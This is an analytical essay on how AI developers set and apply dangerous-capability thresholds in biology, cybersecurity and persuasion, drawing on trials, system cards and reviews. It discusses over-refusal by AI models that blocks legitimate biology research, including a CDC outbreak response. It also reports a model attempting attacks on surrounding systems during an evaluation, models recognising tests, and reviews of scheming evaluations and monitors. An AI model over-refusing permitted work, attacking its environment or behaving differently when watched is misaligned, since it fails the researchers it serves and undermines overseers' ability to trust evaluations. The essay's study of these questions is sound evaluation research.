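Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was "largely justified", although they did not consider the tests strong evidence that a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon. They thought the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not show much more. Their defence therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a developer should first show that a model is dangerous could accept everything they say about the tests and still reject the decision.

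The people most sceptical of the danger emphasise physical obstacles, such as the need for hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. If these obstacles would stop nearly everyone a model might help, the safeguards inconvenience legitimate users for little benefit. Ho and Berg reply that experts discussing synthetic viruses don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. They conclude that the objections have some force but don't rule out the danger.

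The forum post makes the opposite criticism of Anthropic, that it weakened a commitment. Ho and Berg also give a reason to worry about too little caution, since a developer can avoid safety requirements by testing biological capabilities less thoroughly or reporting less of what it finds. They considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 overall, but nobody knew how it would perform on Anthropic's weapons-planning trial. Two companies could therefore place similar models on different sides of a safety threshold, and outsiders would have no common test for judging which company was right.

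### OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, the company said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*, OpenAI also promised not to release any High model without strong protections.

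A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out multi-step tasks. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI was treating the agent as High because it might give a novice that kind of help. OpenAI said that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition but had chosen a precautionary approach. It repeated this wording for GPT-5, in a passage copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

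OpenAI's definition concerns what novices can achieve, and in July 2025 nobody had finished a large trial that measured this. The rating is therefore better read as evidence that OpenAI could no longer be confident that ChatGPT agent wouldn't give novices dangerous help, not as a finding that it did.

### Biology ratings after the Active Site trial

Active Site's results, published in February 2026, bear directly on both decisions, and Claude Opus 4 was one of the models the novices could use. Anthropic had said in its report on the Claude 4 models that it was funding longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, so it evidently thought such evidence could matter.

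OpenAI didn't change its biology rating after the trial. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, kept that level for the versions it released in August, and gave GPT-6.2 the same level in November. This doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the trial, because these models were newer than the ones the novices had used, and Rodriguez and colleagues had good reasons to expect newer models to help more.

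The trial's implications for Opus 4 are less clear. In its planning trial, Anthropic had treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. Active Site's 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates had an upper limit of 2.62, about half that. Taken at face value, this puts mid-2025 models below Anthropic's fivefold level, at least for novices.

But the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic compared scores for written plans, and Active Site compared the shares of people who finished three laboratory tasks. A 2.6-fold increase in the number of people who can make a virus might be worrying even if the same increase in the quality of a plan is not. Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that a laboratory trial could overstate uplift by giving participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by ending too soon and recruiting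 less determined people. A developer that must show a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold would have trouble doing so with Active Site's trial alone.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

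GPT-5.6 had stayed at High because, in OpenAI's tests, its two stronger versions could not carry out a complete attack on their own. They could find flaws and pieces of an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

Astra's case was less clear at first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The announcement was based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, and contained no scores. OpenAI nevertheless paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever Astra worked as an agent, including during training.

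By 1 September, OpenAI had much more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

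Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that let it run commands on the computer once someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

The main change between August and September was that OpenAI had seen Astra do something very close to what the definition describes. Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody knew about, and someone could run each exploit to see whether it worked. The equivalent in biology would be to watch novices make a virus with a model's help. Active Site took more than a year to arrange this with a harmless virus.

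OpenAI still had to use some judgement. The definition requires success against many systems, but the announcement describes work on only one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI did not say how much guidance the experts gave. Later results made the Critical rating look sounder. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few approved customers, and rated it Critical as well. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The number of flaws is impressive, but they again come from one browser and one operating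 system.

### Why a Critical rating did not stop the release

OpenAI can release a model despite a Critical rating. It decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, with advanced hacking limited at first to a small group of testers. Once OpenAI stopped arguing that the model was incapable of causing such harm, its decision depended on tests of the safeguards.

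Some of those tests looked encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when people tried to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra attempted none.

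A safeguard test can be wrong in the same way as a capability test. An attacker who can make repeated attempts might get through even if the model refuses 91.5% of them. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record in the simulated attack is also less reassuring if it recognised the simulation, and thezvi describes the model as already highly aware of when someone is testing it. OpenAI also used monitors that can stop a suspicious action, so it didn't rely only on Astra's good behaviour.

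### The levels assigned to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, it rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so the cybersecurity rating could not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than the model before it. Outside evaluators disagreed on this. According to thezvi, AISI put the model at the frontier for hacking, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suggests OpenAI may need a fifth level.

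Biology was harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports its tests for High and Critical biological capabilities separately. The model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical tests. OpenAI had no threshold for the simulated laboratory project, so it could measure how much the model could do but couldn't tell whether that was enough to reach a higher level.

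OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 at High in biology but started preparing for Critical, and is working out four scenarios to guide its safeguards. thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, and would worry more if it were not already rated Critical in cybersecurity. A strict rating in one domain can reduce the harm from a mistaken rating in another when the same safeguards help in both, such as limits on who can use the least restricted versions. Safeguards specific to hacking would give less protection against a mistake in biology.

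A test of refusals had the clearest effect on the release of any outside biology test. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, to help get dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening. The model refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had always blocked these requests, but the classifiers offer less protection if someone gets around them or has permission to switch them off.

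Refusals are easy to check, and this problem had an obvious fix. SecureBio's mixed results on the model's biological knowledge were harder to act on, and OpenAI kept its rating at High.

### What the rules say about scores that are too low or too high

The developers' rules and test methods deal mainly with scores that are too low. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" works as a safety margin, because a model can require stronger safeguards before anyone shows that it has reached the threshold. But the phrase doesn't specify a distance, so outsiders can't tell whether scoring 10% below the threshold is far enough.

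OpenAI tries to avoid missing capabilities partly by running its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting. It said of the August versions of GPT-5.6 that this gives "an upper bound of capabilities". That may be true for the settings it offers ordinary users, but an attacker could get more from the model with better tools or further training.

AISI, by contrast, said its own results show only the least the models it tested can do, and that their full capabilities probably go further. In December 2026 it published a test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to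 succeed.

The same test also had an error that made it too easy. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the setup mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could have got into the network from outside. The task was still hard for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. AISI plans to fix the error and test the models from starting points both outside and inside the network. It could report both that the models might be more capable than the test showed and that the test had given them an unfair advantage, so it did not have to choose between the two biases.

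Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" and OpenAI's "cannot rule out" don't specify how far a developer should discount a high score on an indirect test. Developers do have other ways to correct for scores that are too high. OpenAI replaced a hacking test when it suspected that Astra might have seen the answers, and kept GPT-5.6 at High because the model could not complete an attack. Anthropic can remove safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI could make its corrections because evaluators could watch the model succeed or fail at something close to the real task. In biology, Anthropic's option to remove safeguards is useful only if someone produces good enough evidence that they are unnecessary.

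### How independent reviewers rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked for more exact rules in 12 developers' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the policies on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could close much of the gap without new research.

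Developers scored especially low on the part of a framework that turns test results into decisions. SaferAI wants a developer to state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then work out which test results would require which level of protection. It also wants thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. No developer scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

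These scores are based on developers' written commitments, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. SaferAI also chose the standard, which comes from a framework that some of its staff helped write. A developer might reasonably argue that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic. The ratings are better evidence that outsiders can't predict a developer's decision from its policy than that the decision will be bad.

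Vague wording matters more now that the law refers to these policies. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets risk management criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. These fines could discourage companies from making exact promises, because a promise to observe a precise threshold is easier to break than a promise to act "as appropriate".

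### Persuasion without a threshold

Persuasion plays almost no part in these decisions. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion, but its assessment categories for GPT-6.2 were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 measures against misuse were meant to address only threats related to CBRN weapons.

Without a threshold, persuasion gets no rating, so a biased persuasion score can't make the rating wrong. AISI's researchers found that models could out-argue champion debaters, and that most of the persuasive effect was gone ten months later. Either finding could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether persuasion needs stronger safeguards, but neither would have changed the levels OpenAI gave GPT-6.2.

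A developer could still notice the problem by looking for dangers outside its existing categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that few developers had committed to doing so. Most scored close to zero on having a process to identify previously unknown risks.

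## What each bias implies for setting and applying thresholds

A developer applying a threshold needs to know how much weight to give a test result. If evaluators elicit too little of a model's capability, a failed test is weak evidence that the model is safe. A passed test is weak evidence of danger if the test is a loose proxy that harmless models can also pass.

### Sensitivity and specificity

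Medicine calls these properties *sensitivity* and *specificity*. A model passes a test if it completes the task that worries the evaluators. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that pass, and specificity is the share of harmless models that fail. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that pass.

Under-elicitation (low e in the earlier algebra) lowers sensitivity because some dangerous models fail the test. A loose proxy (low t) lets some harmless models pass, which lowers specificity.

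*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of weak evidence from failed tests. Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not scheme, partly because they did poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the models did not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours tested, but only weak support for the broader claim that they lacked the awareness that would matter in real use.

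Kaur argues that evaluators need to know how a test performs on both dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose one team of testers gets a positive result from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, while a second team's rates are 90% and 10%. Five failed attempts by the first team would be weaker evidence of safety than one by the second, yet the teams would look equally good to anyone who saw only the 90% figure.

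### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. Releasing a dangerous model without them (a miss) would cost 50 times as much as adding them to a harmless model (a false alarm). If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the developer should add the safeguards when:

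50 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/51, or about 2%

The developer then runs a test with 90% specificity, and the model fails. The probability that it is dangerous anyway is:

0.10 × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [0.10 × (1 − sensitivity) + 0.90 × 0.90]

If poor elicitation has left the test with 50% sensitivity, the answer is 5.8%, and the developer should still add the safeguards. If better elicitation has raised sensitivity to 95%, the answer is 0.6%, and the developer doesn't need them.

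Now suppose the developer uses a loose proxy that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. A pass raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 15%, while a failure lowers it to 1.4%, which is enough to clear the model. Righetti made the same complaint about biology tests in 2024. The leading models now beat experts on most of those tests, so developers mostly see passes, which are less useful than failures.

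The right decision also depends on the cost ratio.

| What the developer knows | Chance the model is dangerous | Miss costs 50 times as much (act above 2%) | 10 times (act above 9.1%) | 5 times (act above 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result yet | 10% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Failed the well-elicited test | 0.6% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Failed the poorly elicited test | 5.8% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
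| Passed the poorly elicited test | 36% | Act | Act | Act |
| Failed the loose proxy | 1.4% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Passed the loose proxy | 15% | Act | Act | Don't act |

At 50 to 1, the developer would add safeguards before running any test, so only a convincing failure can change the decision. At 5 to 1, it would add no safeguards before testing, and a pass on the loose proxy wouldn't change that decision. Someone who mainly fears missing a dangerous model should therefore want better elicitation, and someone who mainly fears needless restrictions should want better proxies.

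A developer can face a different ratio for each precaution. Pausing development of a harmless model is a much worse mistake than adding a filter to it, so the ratio for a pause is lower. A 15% chance that the model is dangerous could justify a filter but not a pause.

The starting estimate also matters. If the developer had started at 30% instead of 10%, even the well-elicited test would leave a 2.3% chance of danger after a failure, and at 50 to 1 the safeguards would have to stay.

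### Where real numbers could come from

To measure a test's sensitivity, evaluators need models they already know are dangerous. Kaur calls such a model a positive control, and says that developers often build them but almost never report how often their tests detect the dangerous ability. Password-locked models could work, since researchers know which abilities the password hides. In computer security, evaluators could also use GPT-6 Astra, which has broken into a well-protected browser. If Astra failed a cheaper hacking test, that test would not be sensitive enough.

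Biology has no equivalent control, because nobody has shown that a model enables novices to make a dangerous virus. Kaur warns that even a good control will overstate a test's sensitivity if the new model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

Measuring specificity requires models that score well but are harmless in practice. Active Site's trial is the closest example in biology, since models that beat virologists on written tests gave beginners no clear help in finishing the core tasks. But one trial isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, and the same models might have helped experts.

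The cost ratio is a value judgement, and developers seldom state it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. A developer may also choose a lower ratio than the public would, because it loses sales when it restricts a model, while most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to the company.

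Error rates also mean little until the developer defines what counts as dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes companies for often not specifying whether they mean danger in the hands of a novice or an expert. A model could be harmless in a novice's hands but dangerous in an expert's, so the same test would have different error rates under each definition.

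### Margins that differ by domain

Developers can allow for uncertain scores with a safety margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they usually set this margin as a number of months or an amount of "effective compute", a measure of how much training a model has had. Both measures describe the model's overall progress and don't reflect how well evaluators can test a particular ability.

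The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, asks for a margin appropriate to each risk. In setting it, developers must account for under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, later improvements in the model, and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. Past accuracy could justify a larger margin, or a smaller one if earlier assessments turned out to be too alarming. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the code also requires elicitation that matches what potential attackers could do.

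In computer security, evaluators could base much of the margin on measurements. They can measure how quickly a score rises with the token budget, estimate what budget an attacker could afford, and allow for progress before the next evaluation. They would then need a separate, less certain adjustment for defenders.

A biology margin based on written test scores would do little, because those scores are already very high. It would make more sense to base the margin on tests closer to laboratory work, and to account for skilled users as well as beginners.

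For persuasion, the margin depends on the kind of harm. A rough correction for lasting political influence is the 1.7-fold gain from the best combination of model, prompt and training, multiplied by the 15% of the effect that remained after ten months. That is about a quarter of the original score, before allowing for the difficulty of finding an audience. For fraud, where the effect needs to last only until the victim pays, the correction could be the full 1.7. These figures come from different experiments, so they only illustrate how far apart the corrections can be.

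A single correction factor would fail even within computer security. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt, about 14 times as many. But extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking score, so multiplying that score by 14 would have made no sense.

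Barnett and Thiergart also object to safety margins in general, because a margin works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, and they see no guarantee of this. For example, a new elicitation method could reveal the warning signs and the ability at the same time. A wider margin gives developers more time when progress is gradual, but it may give them no extra time when a model's ability jumps.

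Letting developers set a different margin for each domain also gives them more chances to choose convenient ones. The EU's code partly addresses this by requiring them to justify their margins to the AI Office and to describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

### Why the biases can't be left to cancel

If one bias makes scores too low and the other makes them too high, the errors can cancel in the total and still leave individual decisions wrong, so having opposite biases is not a reason to leave the scores uncorrected. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and a test flags 10 models, only one of which is dangerous. The test flags the right number of models but identifies the dangerous ones no better than choosing 10 at random would.

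If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the nine misses and nine false alarms would be as bad as 459 false alarms. The developer would do better to ignore the test and add safeguards to all 100 models, which would cause only 90 false alarms.

Even if the biases canceled out for one model, they might not for the next. In RAND's hacking exercises, transfer rose sharply within a year as an agent replaced chatbots, so a correction that was right for the chatbots would have understated the danger from the agent. The balance would also differ between attackers, since an expert can use advice that a novice can't.

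### Harder tests

In a 2024 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Righetti responded to the problem of loose proxies by imagining a demanding virus-making experiment. He also urged people to agree in advance on which results would justify burdensome action. Otherwise a developer could pass one hard test after another and people could still object that the real task is harder. OpenAI once treated a score of 8 out of 10 from an expert as a sign of increased concern, but the researchers admitted that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily.

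Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a pause based on a loose proxy would be hard to justify to the people it would burden, even if the developer's own calculation supported it.

Righetti suggests keeping such an experiment safe by using a defective virus that would cause mild, treatable symptoms at worst. A trusted team working with law enforcement could carry out the most dangerous steps separately.

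The drawback of a harder test is that more of the dangerous models fail it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass. A pass would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 40%, but a failure would lower it only to 7.6%. A developer that waited for a pass before acting would miss 70% of dangerous models. It would do better to use the loose proxy to clear weak models, put inexpensive safeguards on those that pass it, and use the hard test to decide on drastic measures.

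*Biorisk-gym*, a prototype test, is meant to provide similar evidence before a release by simulating a malicious user in a long conversation with the model. This is much faster than a trial with people, but the simulated user doesn't have to grow anything, so a pass wouldn't show how much of the model's help would be useful in a laboratory.

### Laboratory trials twice a year

In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, separately from model releases. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks still indicate real uplift. Companies could pool money for the trials, or government AI institutes could run them. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost as much as Active Site's. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run the trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

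He gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of an informative future result. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect that, since it had a 73% chance of detecting a rise of about 11 points, but it could easily miss a smaller uplift.

Using the trials to calibrate a benchmark would be harder. Two trials a year would produce only four results in two years, probably all for models with similar, very high scores. These results could show that models had become useful to novices, but not at which score this happened. Including a weaker model in each trial would give a wider range of scores to compare. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, but distinguishing its effect from another model's would take more participants.

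Righetti would rely on this schedule only where developers can at least partly reverse a release. If a trial reveals a problem with a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

The EU's code includes recalling a model among a developer's options. But nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a recall would do little about existing copies.

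The cost ratio can reflect this. Suppose a mistaken release does harm at a steady rate until it is corrected, and the developer could correct it after six months if the model ran on the developer's own servers, but only after five years if the weights were published. The second mistake would do ten times as much harm. In the worked example, the ratio would rise from 50 to 500, and the developer would have to act whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 0.2%. Even the well-elicited test would no longer be enough to clear the model, because it left a 0.6% chance of danger after a failure.

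Five years may be too long, because better models would probably become available to attackers in the meantime. The harm from a model on a company's servers isn't fully reversible either. Tightening the safeguards won't undo an attack that has already happened, and someone may have stolen the weights. These points narrow the difference between the two kinds of release, but an open-weight model still needs stronger evidence of safety.

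### Building safeguards before proof arrives

Righetti separates when to start building safeguards from when they have to work. Filters for weapons-related questions probably took months to develop, so a developer that started only after a trial found danger would finish them too late. Anthropic avoided this problem with Claude Opus 4 by preparing its safeguards early. Using safeguards early also gives a developer time to find weaknesses and block fewer harmless questions.

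The objection is that a safeguard is easier to switch on than off. If a company removes a filter and an attack follows, people will blame the company, but few will notice the research that the filter prevented. Righetti suggests thinking in advance about which results should trigger a safeguard, and it would make sense to do the same for results that should lead to its removal.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends strengthening safeguards gradually as uplift grows within a capability level. A developer's response would then depend less on a single yes-or-no judgment, and a moderate error in the score would do less damage.

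Developers also need an incentive to test for dangerous abilities, since a sensitive test is more likely to lead to restrictions on their own products. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes some legal protection for developers that submit models to testing and address the risks it identifies. It also calls for independent biology tests of any model the United States government buys or deploys. If the tests were insensitive, developers could gain legal protection even though the tests had missed serious risks, so a government would need evidence of how often the tests detect an ability the model is known to have.

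### What over-caution costs

The harm from false alarms goes beyond a developer's lost sales. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking models about a treatment that breaks open human cells in patients' samples, a method used in identifying infections from DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models in the comparison answered, and an expert colleague rated two of the open-weight answers above Opus 5's. This was a single question, but the refusal only gave the researcher a reason to use a different model, since the information was still available elsewhere.

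More refusals don't necessarily mean better protection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched requests about protein design that differed in how dangerous the target protein or its source was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured how well each model distinguished the risk levels. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked only seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. Even those requests could be legitimate, since a protein that binds to a toxin might become a treatment.

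Safeguards often respond to wording, which is part of the problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that a model may refuse a routine task that contains a suspicious word but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Better design could reduce both errors. *BioTIER* (2026), which compared 52 models, concludes that models can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more harmless biology. GovAI wants developers to publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the recitals endorse precaution when scientific evidence is incomplete, but also call for methods that don't unduly reduce useful biomedical abilities.

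Refusals can do the most damage in an emergency. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The ratio should include harm like this. If a false alarm does five times as much harm as the developer in the worked example assumed, the ratio falls from 50 to 10, and the model's failure on the poorly elicited test becomes strong enough evidence to clear it.

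False alarms can also make later warnings less credible. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for potentially harmful work on pathogens or toxins. It did not accuse the researchers of planning weapons, but said all had tried to get around its restrictions. According to the Greek outlet Dnews, the virologist Kristian Andersen told Science that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that strong claims with little public evidence could lead governments to overreact and hold back useful research. That is one person's opinion, but the worry about credibility fits the worked example, since people who think a company raises the alarm over most harmless cases will barely change their minds when it raises another.

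Over-caution in one domain also uses up time that evaluators could spend on others. If developers assign most of their evaluators to biology because they have to decide whether models cross its thresholds, fewer will be available to study persuasion, for which OpenAI has no threshold, or to look for uncategorised risks. A neglected domain produces few alarming scores, which may then look like a reason to keep neglecting it. Developers could avoid this by reserving some evaluators' time for risks outside their existing categories.
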